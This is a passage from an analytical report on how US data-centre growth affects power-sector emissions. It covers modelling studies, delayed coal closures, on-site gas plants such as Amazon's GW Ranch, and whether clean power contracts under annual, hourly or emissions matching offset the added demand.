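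*Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reaches a similar range using a modified version of Cambium's construction model. Without stronger clean-energy policies, data centres would raise annual US power-plant emissions by 19% to 29%, as Common Dreams reports. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but these models all select the cheapest plants for the country as a whole, so they could all be wrong in the same way about how utilities and developers behave.

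*Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (Shao, Yu and Wong, 2025) models a single planner who decides, over 15 years, where to put data centres in PJM and which power plants to build or close, to reduce both costs and emissions. In the model, the region can support data centres with a peak demand of up to 55 gigawatts, and emissions are 5.6% lower than if the data centres and power plants were planned separately. Both cases include the data centres, so the 5.6% is the benefit of coordination and doesn't show that the data centres lower emissions. No real agency has as much control over PJM as this planner, because private companies make most of these decisions.

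Huang and colleagues report that the IEA expects more than half of the additional electricity for data centres worldwide through 2035 to come from non-renewable sources. "Non-renewable" includes nuclear power, so the fossil share is smaller. The IEA expects gas generation for data centres to rise by 220 to 285 TWh, mainly in the United States and the Middle East. At 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, that is about 90 to 115 million tonnes a year. The projection covers which plants will supply the data centres, and the change in total emissions could be larger, because some of the renewable power counted as theirs might otherwise have replaced coal or gas elsewhere.

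### Gas prices, turbines, queues and tax credits

Cheap gas lowers a grid's emissions but can raise the emissions that a data centre adds. In the model NC State describes, when gas prices are low, gas plants have already displaced much of the coal generation before the data centres arrive. Many gas plants then have little room to increase output, so coal plants meet more of the new demand. High gas prices leave more coal in the starting mix but make new wind and solar farms competitive, and these meet more of the added demand.

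Rhodium also finds the largest increase in 2035 with cheap fossil fuels, though new gas plants are a major reason in that case. Its scenarios change fuel prices and clean-technology costs together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

Turbine shortages can work in either direction. Lee, Agustin and colleagues (2026) include construction times explicitly in *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads*, a model of a simplified grid similar to the one in Texas. The capacity available in year t is

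C(t) = C(0) + all capacity ordered up to year t − w

where w is the construction time in years. A gas plant ordered in 2027 with a construction time of five years can't supply anyone before 2032, while a solar farm that takes two years can start in 2029. In the central case, total generating capacity grows by 84% over seven years, with solar farms first and gas plants and batteries alongside them. If gas plants take longer to build, the model chooses more wind, solar and power lines.

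A turbine shortage should therefore lower the long-run rate if wind and solar developers can get permits and grid connections. If they can't, existing coal and gas plants run more, and for longer, as they do in Rhodium's results for 2030.

Cambium strictly limits new connections in the near term. For 2025, the model can build only projects that already have a signed connection agreement, and for 2028 only those already in the queue. Until 2034, it also adds 10% to construction costs if a state installs a technology at 130% to 175% of its previous record pace, and 50% if the pace is higher. It never lets the pace more than double. These limits keep the near-term results closer to industry forecasts, but the growth penalties are partly based on the analysts' judgement. Gagnon and colleagues advise people mainly interested in the 2020s to use recent measured data instead.

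Tax credits may explain part of the change in the Texas results. Wade and colleagues assumed that the Inflation Reduction Act would stay in force, though they warned that Congress might repeal it. The 2026 article considers reinstating federal incentives for renewable power and finds that this would reduce both the cost and the emissions of data-centre growth. The team may have changed other inputs too, so comparing the two Texas results doesn't isolate the effect of the credits.

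### Coal plants that stay open longer

Postponed closures can add a lot of emissions. Wade and colleagues project that more than 25 gigawatts of coal plants that would otherwise retire will keep running, largely to serve data centres. At the 2025 average capacity factor of 48.7%, 25 gigawatts of coal would generate about 107 TWh a year and emit roughly 107 million tonnes. That would be almost 40% of the 275 million tonnes that Wade and colleagues attribute to data centres and cryptocurrency mining.

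The 25 gigawatts is the model's least-cost result, and nobody has counted that many postponed closures. Owners have other reasons to keep coal plants open. Rising gas prices made coal more profitable in 2025, replacement plants are often late, and federal policy now favours coal.

Utilities' plans give the most direct evidence linking data-centre growth to delayed plant closures. According to Huang and colleagues, Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, has said in planning documents that data-centre growth could require it to postpone some fossil-plant closures. But Dominion also mentions other demand and limits on power lines, and the delays occur only in some of its scenarios. Georgia Power was more definite in its 2025 plan, where it postponed coal closures scheduled for 2028 and cited rapid growth in demand, most of it from data centres.

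Federal orders to keep plants open are harder to attribute to data centres. In May 2025, the US Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, days before it was due to close. The department cited a risk of power shortages in the Midwest and has renewed the order repeatedly. If the 1,400 MW plant ran at the average capacity factor for coal plants, it would emit about 6 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The net increase would be about 3.6 million tonnes if gas plants would otherwise have supplied the power.

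Data centres are responsible for that increase only if the department would have let the plant close without them. Data centres add to the demand growth that worries officials, but the administration also supports coal for other reasons. If the plant would have stayed open anyway, data centres didn't keep it open, although a new one could still make it generate more electricity. The evidence therefore supports a link between data centres and delayed closures in a few fast-growing regions, but it doesn't support a national total.

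Cambium can't measure how delayed closures affect emissions, because its model closes every plant with an announced closure date by that date, however much demand there is. Its long-run marginal emission rates are therefore too low in places where utilities postpone announced closures because of data centres.

### Does new demand pay for a cleaner grid?

Supporters of data-centre growth are partly right that large, reliable customers help to finance new clean power plants. Without any new plants, existing coal and gas would have to supply most of the added demand for as long as that demand lasted. State clean-power rules strengthen the effect. If a state requires 40% of electricity sales to be clean, each extra MWh sold requires another 0.4 MWh of clean power. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh supply the rest, the data centre adds 0.24 tonnes for each MWh it uses, instead of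 0.4.

That still adds emissions. Total emissions would fall only if the new demand brought about enough clean power to cover its own use and displace existing fossil generation. Gagnon and Cole found this for only one of their 31 load patterns, an addition concentrated in the afternoon. It led to new solar farms that also generated power in other daylight hours. Load added mostly at night led to little new construction and had much higher emissions. A data centre that runs around the clock needs power at night too, so the afternoon result doesn't apply to it.

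Rhodium's results show how the argument can mislead. In its baseline scenario, new clean plants generate enough by 2030 to meet all the growth in US demand and replace much of the retiring coal capacity. When Rhodium raises data-centre demand, almost no more clean capacity opens by 2030. A data-centre company could therefore truthfully say that clean power had grown faster than demand, even though most of the new plants would have been built anyway and, with less demand, would have displaced more coal and gas.

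The grid can also become cleaner overall while data centres add emissions. In Rhodium's higher-demand scenario, US power-sector emissions in 2035 are 6% to 22% below their 2024 level, but they would be even lower with the baseline demand. In western PJM, however, Wade and colleagues project that coal power exports to Virginia will raise the average emissions rate from 0.42 to 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

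Data centres also compete with everyone else for turbines, transformers and construction workers. Rhodium expects their demand to raise the cost of all new supply and grid upgrades. This could slow the replacement of old coal plants in regions with few data centres.

The argument is more promising for technologies that are still expensive. Technology companies are investing in advanced nuclear, geothermal and carbon capture projects, and early orders could make later plants cheaper for every buyer. Rhodium considers this effect important but hard to quantify, and thinks most of the benefit will come further in the future. The projections capture little of it because they mostly assume future technology costs rather than calculate them. Cambium's scenarios, for example, leave out small modular reactors, so extra demand can't make them cheaper in the model.

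## Gas plants built on site for data centres

Some developers build a gas plant next to the data centre and run on that, at least until they get a grid connection. Getting one can take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a February 2026 analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks US power and data-centre projects. The wait includes working out which new lines and transformers the site needs, and then building them.

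On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but the difference is small compared with the revenue from computing. In the mid-2026 edition of *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas puts an AI data centre's revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts). If on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour, one gigawatt running all year would cost an extra $438 million, about 4% of that revenue, whereas a year's delay would lose all of it.

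The emissions from an off-grid plant are much easier to identify than those from a grid. The plant supplies only the data centre, so it burns the gas for any extra megawatt-hour the data centre uses. Its average and short-run marginal emission rates are almost the same, and anyone can calculate them from its fuel use and output without a regression or a dispatch model.

The effect of building an on-site plant still depends on how the data centre would otherwise have got its power. If it would have joined the grid, the added emissions are only the difference between the on-site plant's emissions and those of the grid plants that would have raised their output to supply it. On-site plants also compete with other buyers for gas and turbines, as Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues point out in *The Power Behind AI*, a July 2026 report for the Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental watchdog.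 High gas prices moved US generation towards coal in 2025, so a large number of off-grid gas plants could increase emissions from coal plants on the grid by pushing up the price of gas.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A simple-cycle turbine burns gas, uses the hot exhaust to spin its blades and releases the remaining heat. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for another turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders to drive pistons, as car engines do. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

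Engineers measure efficiency by heat rate, the fuel energy needed for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so a plant that needs 10,688 Btu of fuel to generate one is 32% efficient. Burning gas releases about 53 kg of CO2 per million Btu, and multiplying this by the heat rate gives the emission rates in the table. The table uses the same heat rates as Bird and colleagues. The shares come from Cleanview's tracker, quoted by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*.

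| Technology | Heat rate (Btu/kWh) | Efficiency | CO2 from the plant (kg/MWh) | Share of planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 10,688 | 32% | 570 | 46% |
| Reciprocating engine | 9,025 | 38% | 480 | 34% |
| Fuel cell | not given | not given | not given | 14% |
| Combined-cycle plant | 7,614 | 45% | 400 | about 0% |

The remaining 6% is unattributed. These shares are rough, because developers have named their equipment for only about 30% of the planned capacity.

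Bird and colleagues found a very different share for combined-cycle plants, 29% of the capacity they counted. At least 16 of the projects on their list, with 40.9 GW, plan to use them. They generally took developers' public statements about technology at face value, while Cleanview looks for equipment in permits and orders. Construction times make Cleanview's estimate more plausible for the next few years. According to the energy consultancy Enverus, engines, smaller turbines and fuel cells typically start running within 18 to 24 months, while a large combined-cycle plant can take up to 80 months, which saves little time for a developer trying to avoid a seven-year wait.

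### Methane

Natural gas is mostly methane, some of which leaks from wells and pipelines or passes through engines unburned. Hausfather assumes that 2.3% of production leaks before it reaches the plant and that engines fail to burn 2.8% of the methane they take in. Over a century, a tonne of methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as a tonne of CO2.

A simple-cycle turbine burns about 200 kg of gas per megawatt-hour, so about 4.7 kg leaks upstream. An engine burns about 170 kg, with 4.0 kg leaking upstream and another 4.8 kg passing through the engine. In kilograms of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour, the totals are roughly

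turbine: 570 + 4.7 × 30 ≈ 710

engine: 470 + (4.0 + 4.8) × 30 ≈ 730

The engine's CO2 is 470 rather than 480 because the unburned gas produces no CO2. Hausfather's own figures, based on manufacturers' heat rates, are about 705 for turbines and 740 for engines.

Jenny Martos, who runs a gas-plant tracker at Global Energy Monitor, told Grist that engines are less efficient than turbines and generally produce more emissions. The heat rates above show that engines are more efficient, at least compared with simple-cycle turbines. But she may be right about total emissions, because methane slip more than offsets the benefit of the engines' lower fuel use.

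Each extra percentage point of methane leakage adds about 60 kg of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour for a simple-cycle turbine, and Hausfather notes that many off-grid sites are in gas-producing regions with high leakage. The time horizon matters even more. Over 20 years, methane has about 80 times the effect of CO2, which would raise the totals to roughly 950 kg for turbines and 1,170 kg for engines.

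### Cleaner or dirtier than the grid?

Hausfather compares on-site plants mainly with average grid power. Turbines and engines emit 63% to 80% more than the averages for Texas, PJM and the whole country when methane is included, and 31% to 63% more on CO2 alone. He also compares them with local averages in seven places where developers are planning off-grid sites. In six, they emit 36% to 95% more than the grid. In the seventh, Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal generates nearly 60% of the power, their emissions are about the same as the grid's.

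But a data centre that joined the grid would not run on the average mix, so the next table compares the same two on-site technologies with plants that might supply it. The figures for existing gas plants start from 400 or 500 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour and add 25% for upstream methane, the same proportion as for the simple-cycle turbine, and 3% for losses in power lines. The figure for a new combined-cycle plant is worked back from Hausfather's percentages. The coal figure includes line losses but not methane from mines.

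| What the grid would have supplied | kg CO2e/MWh | On-site turbine (705) | On-site engine (740) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mix | 411–433 | +63% to +72% | +71% to +80% |
| New combined-cycle plant | about 455 | +55% | +63% |
| Existing gas plant, 400 kg CO2 | 515 | +37% | +44% |
| Existing gas plant, 500 kg CO2 | 644 | +9% | +15% |
| Existing coal plant, 1,000 kg CO2 | 1,030 | −32% | −28% |

The emissions gap between on-site gas plants and a new combined-cycle plant is almost as large as the gap with the grid average, because a new combined-cycle plant emits only slightly more than today's average mix. The gap is smaller by about half or more when the comparison is with existing gas plants, and on-site gas plants emit less than coal plants. Hausfather's advice to connect data centres to the grid could therefore raise emissions at first where coal plants have the spare capacity. The Dallas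 Fed's simulation put the Ohio valley near the coal end of its ranking, and Ohio has 10 of the 74 plants that Bird and colleagues counted, second only to Texas with 32.

Over a longer period, grid power compares better with on-site gas. In the earlier example of a 100 MW load that lasts 15 years, supplying the load from the grid added 3.4 million tonnes of CO2 if developers responded mostly with wind and solar, and 5.5 million if they responded with gas. A simple-cycle gas plant on site would emit about 7.5 million. An off-grid gas plant also can't reduce its output when the grid has plenty of wind or solar power, as Hausfather points out, unless the site has its own solar panels or later connects to the grid.

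These percentages apply only if the data centre would have been built anyway. If the choice is between a gas plant now and a grid connection in seven years, building on site also adds several years of computing, and each megawatt-hour used in those years counts for the full 705 or 740 kg.

### Amazon's plant in Texas

Amazon has bought GW Ranch in Pecos County, West Texas, where a 35-turbine gas plant is to power a data-centre campus. Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, reports that the state issued the plant's air permit in January 2026 and that satellite images showed land clearing in July. The original developer, Pacifico Energy, promised first power in the first half of 2027 and a path to more than 5 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026).

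The *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* from the Texas environmental regulator (TCEQ) lists proposed greenhouse gas emissions of 33.2 million short tons (30.1 million tonnes) a year. At that level, the site would probably be the largest single source in the country. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, compares it with the James H. Miller coal plant in Alabama, which emitted a little over 20 million tons in 2024, the most of any US power plant that year.

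An air permit limits a plant's emissions based on its "potential to emit", which assumes that the equipment runs as hard as the permit allows. At GW Ranch, the turbines have a combined rating of 7.65 GW, but the permit describes a nominal output of 5 GW. An off-grid site needs spare turbines because it can't draw power from the grid during a breakdown.

The plant will use only simple-cycle turbines, according to *The Real Reason Data Center Gas Power Plants Are So Dirty*, an August 2026 article. Supplying a steady 5 GW, or 43.8 TWh a year, at 570 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour would emit about 25 million tonnes a year, some 17% less than the permit allows. If the data centre drew 4 GW on average, the plant would emit about 20 million tonnes. Upstream methane would add about a quarter to either total.

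The same 43.8 TWh at the Texas grid's average rate would come to 14.6 million tonnes. If existing gas plants with a rate of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour supplied it, they would emit 17.5 million. Building on site therefore emits about 10 million tonnes more than the grid by the average rate, or about 7.5 million more by this marginal rate. (It's doubtful that existing plants could take on a 5 GW load for long, so the marginal figure is only an illustration.)

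Pacifico has said it plans up to 750 MW of solar panels at the site. At the US average capacity factor for solar, they would generate about 174 MW on average, or 3.5% of a 5 GW load.

It isn't clear how long the campus will stay off the grid. TCEQ's summary describes the plant as unconnected to the local grid and unable to sell power to it. But Amazon told Webb that it designed the campus to move to grid power "as interconnection timelines allow". If the campus does move, the turbines might become backup, and the grid's marginal emissions rate would apply to the data centre. The turbines could also keep running and sell power, in which case their effect on emissions would depend on which other plants they displaced.

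### Two national totals

Bird and colleagues counted 74 gas plants that would supply US data centres directly, with a combined capacity of 143 GW. They estimate potential emissions of 662 million short tons of CO2-equivalent a year, or about 600 million tonnes. Running 143 GW in every hour of the year would generate about 1,250 TWh, so the total implies

600 million tonnes / 1,250 TWh ≈ 480 kg/MWh

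The figure of 480 kg per megawatt-hour is low for a list of mostly simple-cycle plants, though the combined-cycle projects bring it down. Permits also seem to lower it. GW Ranch's permitted emissions, divided by a full year's output at 7.65 GW, come to only 450 kg per megawatt-hour, although its turbines emit about 570, so the permit evidently doesn't allow for all 35 turbines at full power all year. The 480 kg figure is therefore not a good measure of how efficient the plants would be. It also leaves out methane leaks from wells and pipelines.

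Bloomberg's estimate is about half as large. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, used a BloombergNEF list of 99 proposed plants with 126 GW. They estimate 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year if the plants run at 60% of capacity. That works out at 662 TWh and, again, 480 kg per megawatt-hour. The two estimates therefore differ almost entirely in capacity and running time:

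(143 / 126) × (100% / 60%) ≈ 1.9

Day and Chediak say they used the fuel consumption of a typical single-cycle generator. At the 570 kg in the table above, their total would be about 378 million tonnes.

They describe 60% as an industry average. US gas plants do run at about 60% of capacity, but a plant that serves a data centre would have steadier demand. Still, 60% is probably closer to the actual rate than 100%. Enverus expects developers to install 31.6 GW of on-site generation to serve 25.5 GW of demand from data centres and other industry, so those plants could average at most 81% of capacity. The data centres won't always run at full load, and if they averaged three quarters of it, the plants would run at about 60%.

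Much of this capacity may never be built. By the end of April 2026, developers had not applied for air permits for projects accounting for 58% of the potential emissions that Bird and colleagues counted. Projects with final permits accounted for 20%, about 121 million tonnes, and only four of these projects were under construction. Griffin Bird told the Texas Tribune that developers had proposed at least 11 more data centres since then, and that it was unclear how many would be built.

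Developers often pursue several sites but intend to build only one. Others run out of money or fail to get approval. Fermi America's Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas, accounts for 40 million of the 662 million tons. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the company had no tenant and so couldn't raise the money, and that satellite images had therefore shown no noticeable construction there for months. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant meant to supply one of OpenAI's sites.

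### How much is running today

In mid-2026, Thomas found only about 2 GW of on-site gas capacity in operation, out of roughly 90 GW that developers had announced. xAI had three quarters of the operating capacity, at two sites near Memphis. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a site entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility couldn't connect it for years.

The fleet has grown quickly since then. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that by November, Cleanview counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, with plans for more than 115 GW. Operating capacity is already close to the low end of the 5 to 13 GW that Thomas expected by the end of 2027.

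The construction figure is harder to interpret. In the mid-2026 count, about 1.1 GW, or 1.2% of the capacity, was under construction. Thomas (2026) wrote in October, in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, that the amount had roughly quadrupled, which would make it a little over 4 GW, not 15.8 GW. Cleanview replaced its periodic reports with a daily tracker that month, so it may have changed what it counts as construction.

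At 60% of capacity, the 4.9 GW in operation would generate about 26 TWh a year and emit 12 to 15 million tonnes of CO2, depending on the mix of engines and turbines. That is about 1% of US power-sector emissions. Finishing everything under construction would add 40 to 47 million tonnes a year, still a small part of Bloomberg's 318 million. With methane included, the plants already running would emit about 18 to 19 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

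## Clean power contracts and whether they offset added demand

Some of the companies planning gas plants for their data centres are also the world's largest buyers of clean power. Amazon, which owns GW Ranch, and Meta were the largest corporate buyers in 2025, according to BloombergNEF (2026). Such purchases let a company report low emissions from its electricity, but they lower total emissions only if they lead someone to build or keep open a clean power plant that would not otherwise have run.

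### Certificates and power purchase agreements

The owner of a clean power plant receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour the plant generates, which carries the right to claim that megawatt-hour as clean. These certificates are called renewable energy certificates in the United States and guarantees of origin in Europe. The owner can sell them separately from the electricity, as "unbundled" certificates. To make the claim, a company retires the certificate so that nobody else can use it.

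A power purchase agreement is a contract to buy a particular plant's output at an agreed price, usually for 10 to 20 years, as Joule Post's *Power Purchase Agreements Now Finance 55.9 GW of Clean Power a Year* (2026) explains. Under a physical agreement, the buyer takes the power through the grid. Under a virtual one, the plant's owner sells the power on the wholesale market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price in cash. Suppose they agree on $64 per megawatt-hour, about what North American solar developers were asking in the third quarter of 2026. If the market price is $40, the buyer pays the owner $24, and if it is $80, the owner pays the buyer $16. The owner earns $64 either way and can borrow against that income to build the plant.

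Unbundled certificates offer much less assurance that added demand is offset. *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (Xu, Ricks and colleagues) cites several studies that found they led to little or no extra clean generation. *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (McClintock, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses Rhodium Group's scoring system, which gives an ordinary US grid connection a score of 0. Adding unbundled certificates raises it to 0.2, a wind or solar contract to 4.7, and a contract with new nuclear or advanced geothermal plants to 7.1. Permanent off-grid gas scores −9.0. The scores reflect both how much an investment could cut emissions and how much capital that takes, so they can't be converted into tonnes.

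A contract with an existing plant may change only who claims the clean power. *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026) describes a technology company that buys more power from a low-emission plant, while one of that plant's customers switches to a higher-emission plant. The technology company's accounted emissions fall, although every plant generates as much as before.

### Annual, hourly and emissions matching

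Under annual matching, a company buys as much clean electricity over a year as it uses, regardless of when that electricity is generated. Under hourly matching, it buys clean electricity generated in the same hour as it uses power, usually on the same grid. Under emissions matching, it buys clean power estimated to avoid as many tonnes of emissions as its demand adds, regardless of where the plant is.

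The same purchases can pass one test and fail another. The next table follows an illustration by Xu and colleagues, with round numbers.

| Hour | Electricity used (MWh) | Clean power bought (MWh) | Marginal rate (t/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | |

Under annual rules, the company has matched 100% of its use. Under hourly rules, the surplus in the first two hours doesn't count, so it has matched 150 of 200 MWh, or 75%. Under emissions matching, its demand added 90 tonnes and its purchases avoided 75, so it still has 15 tonnes to offset.

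Google pledged in 2020 to match its electricity use hour by hour by 2030. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that Google now tracks its clean power hourly. Microsoft has a similar goal. Amazon and Meta favour emissions matching, and the two groups also disagree over the revision of the Scope 2 reporting rules.

### Calculating the net effect

The net effect of a data centre and its clean power purchases is

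net added emissions = D × m₁ − G × m₂ × a

where D is the data centre's demand, m₁ is the marginal emission rate where it uses the power, G is the purchased generation, m₂ is the marginal rate where and when the clean plant generates, and a is the share of the purchased generation that is additional.

A constant 100 MW load uses 876,000 MWh a year and, at 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, adds 438,000 tonnes of emissions. If the company buys the same yearly volume of solar power, and that power avoids 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the purchase avoids only 350,400 tonnes. The solar rate is lower because solar farms generate around midday, when other solar farms may already be cutting their output. Fassett (2025), in *The emissions risks of AI data center buildout*, finds the same pattern in WattTime's data, where clean power bought on a data centre's own grid tends to avoid less than the data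 centre adds.

| Additional share of the solar power | Emissions avoided (t/year) | Net added emissions (t/year) | Reported under annual matching (t/year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 350,400 | 87,600 | 0 |
| Half | 175,200 | 262,800 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 438,000 | 0 |

Emissions matching would require 25% more solar power, for a total of 1,095,000 MWh. The net effect would be zero if all of it were additional, but if only half were, the data centre would still add 219,000 tonnes a year. If the company instead bought from a grid where solar power avoids 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the original 876,000 MWh would be enough as long as at least 62.5% of it was additional.

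A solar farm may not be additional even if its developer could not have built it without the contract, because it may displace another developer's project. When m₂ is a short-run rate, the share a has to account for this displacement. A long-run rate already accounts for displaced plants, so reducing a too would count the displacement twice.

Full power lines can also prevent a clean power purchase from offsetting the demand it is meant to cover. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) describes a small network where a company adds demand at one point and 5 MW of clean capacity at another, but the line between them is already full. Each extra megawatt-hour of demand still adds 1.8 tonnes of emissions.

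### The Princeton and Berlin studies

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, compared the three kinds of matching in a capacity-expansion model of the western United States in 2030. In the main cases, participating buyers accounted for 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand, either in California or in Wyoming and Colorado. They could count only new plants in their own region. The researchers ran the model with and without the purchases and compared total emissions. They also ran it without the buyers' demand, to find how large an emissions cut would fully offset that demand.

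Annual matching and emissions matching had little or no effect on emissions. Buyers chose the cheapest clean power, mostly solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. The extra solar power lowered midday prices, so other developers built less of it, and fossil plants ran about as much as before. Almost none of the contracted power added to the total clean supply, even though every plant was new.

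Hourly matching cut emissions because buyers also had to pay for clean power at times when gas or coal would have been cheaper. In California, removing the demand would have saved roughly 0.25 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and full hourly matching saved more than that. In Wyoming and Colorado, removing the demand would have saved over 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Hourly matching saved as much there only when buyers were limited to established technologies, and in the weakest case it saved 0.2 tonnes.

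Full hourly matching cost buyers up to $27 per megawatt-hour more than ordinary grid power in the main California cases, and $6 to $15 more in Wyoming and Colorado. Annual matching usually cost nothing extra, as one would expect if developers would have built the plants anyway.

These results depend on limits to surplus power sales and on clean electricity policy. When buyers could sell unlimited surplus power, some in Wyoming and Colorado bought more than five times as much wind power as they used and sold the rest. That kept them supplied in most hours, but almost eliminated the emissions benefit. When the team required 80% of the region's electricity to be clean, compared with 74% in the standard case, all three methods reduced emissions, because buyers' clean power came on top of a legal minimum and other developers couldn't build less in response. Annual matching was then the cheapest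 method, at $10 to $40 per tonne, compared with $20 to $100 for hourly matching.

Riepin and Brown (2024), at TU Berlin, modelled the European grid with buyers in Ireland, western Denmark, Germany or Poland. They also required buyers to use new, local plants, and assumed that 10% of commercial and industrial demand took part. For Germany in 2025, annual matching cut national emissions by 11.1 million tonnes a year, and full hourly matching cut them by up to 14 million. Participating demand was 3.8 GW, so the cuts were about 0.33 and 0.42 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Annual matching therefore achieved about 80% of the reduction from hourly matching, whereas in the Princeton model it achieved almost none.

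Most of the extra cost of hourly matching came from the last few percent of demand. In Ireland, buyers with 220 MW of demand needed 1.3 GW of wind and solar for annual matching and up to 4.0 GW, plus batteries, for full hourly matching. Matching 90% to 95% of demand hour by hour cost only slightly more than annual matching. Reaching 98% cost 54% more, and the final 2% more than doubled the cost. With long-duration storage available, full hourly matching cost 42% more than annual matching. Adding plants that can run at any time, such as gas plants with carbon capture, reduced the extra cost to 15%.

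EPRI's *System Effects of Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2025) finds that hourly matching with new, local plants could cut emissions the most, at a premium of $11 to $63 per megawatt-hour nationally and $1 to $130 depending on the region. In EPRI's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, annual matching achieves 13% to 38% of the emissions reduction from hourly matching.

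### The case for emissions matching

In *Impact Accounting and Hourly Matching*, a review for WattTime, Christian and Steinsultz (2025) argue that companies can cut more emissions by buying clean power on the dirtiest grids. They cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, in which emissions matching cost $13 per tonne avoided and hourly matching cost $77 to $161.

WattTime's own global model gives a similar ranking. In the model, companies with a budget of about $4.6 billion avoided 211 million tonnes a year through emissions matching and 45 million through hourly matching. The budget must be a yearly cost, because $4.6 billion would build far too few plants to avoid 211 million tonnes a year. Under hourly matching, buyers had to invest where they used power, mostly in the United States and Europe, whereas under emissions matching they invested in countries such as India, Indonesia and Pakistan.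 According to United Nations figures quoted in the review, avoided emissions are 0.345 tonnes per megawatt-hour in industrialised countries and 0.979 in the dirtiest tenth of grids.

The review also argues that high costs would drive buyers away. If the cost of matching quadrupled and participation had a price elasticity of 0.5, participation would fall by half, so each remaining buyer would have to avoid twice the emissions to maintain the total. WattTime estimates that the loss of buyers under hourly matching would add 42.6 million tonnes a year.

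That argument is weaker for AI companies. At the Princeton study's premium of $27 per megawatt-hour, full hourly matching would cost a constant 100 MW load about $24 million a year, or about 2% of the $1 billion to $1.2 billion in revenue that Cleanview's estimate implies for a site of that size. At $181 per megawatt-hour, the highest figure from He and colleagues, it would cost about $159 million, which could well change a company's decision.

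### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree mainly because they treat competition between clean power projects differently. According to Christian and Steinsultz, Riepin and Brown first chose the plants for everyone else, then added the buyers and their purchases. These purchases couldn't displace anyone's project, so all of them were additional by design. Xu and colleagues let the model choose all the plants together, so buyers' solar farms could displace others. Like Riepin and Brown, He and colleagues assumed that every purchase was additional, as did WattTime's cost studies. The $13 per tonne estimate therefore leaves out the displacement that made emissions matching fail in the Princeton model. If only a tenth of the clean power were additional, the cost would be $130 per tonne.

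The Princeton assumption is more realistic, but its near-zero result depends on generous subsidies from the Inflation Reduction Act, which made wind and solar farms profitable without corporate buyers. Congress has since cut those subsidies, so a contract is now more likely to determine whether a developer can build. But if connection queues limit how many clean plants can open by 2030, as in Rhodium's projection, many contracts will only determine which buyer gets the output. Nobody has measured the additional share for recent US contracts, but these factors suggest it is well above zero and well below one.

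Studies of hydrogen plants, which are large new loads like data centres, support the Princeton result. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) summarises a review which found that annual matching can't guarantee lower emissions, because buyers may choose plants that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching reduced emissions significantly across the studies. But NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* reports that annual matching did nearly as well at much lower cost where clean power laws are strong, which agrees with the Princeton team's 80% case.

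Location explains another part of the disagreement. The Princeton team required buyers to stay in their own region, which removed the main advantage of emissions matching. That advantage is probably real, but its size depends on the emission rate used. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* reports that the ranking of regions changes between average, short-run and long-run rates, and that today's dirtiest grids don't always offer the largest cuts. A solar farm in India could also displace another solar farm if government targets determine how many get built.

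The cost estimates differ partly because the Princeton buyers pool their demand and manage their plants together. Xu and colleagues say this probably understates the cost for a single company.

Both sides agree that counting existing plants defeats the purpose of clean power contracts. In WattTime's European modelling, even 100% hourly matching had almost no effect when buyers could count any clean power already on the grid. This finding does not conflict with the interests of either side's funders. Google, which uses hourly matching, helped to fund the Princeton study, while Apple and Meta helped to fund WattTime's review.

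### What the AI companies have bought

BloombergNEF counted 55.9 GW of corporate clean power deals worldwide in 2025, down 10% from the 2024 record. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed about 27 GW of this, or 49%. Their deals included 5.6 GW of nuclear power, but solar made up the largest share, according to TaiyangNews. By late February 2026, the four companies had contracts for about 135 GW of clean capacity, nearly four times as much as three years earlier, according to S&P Global.

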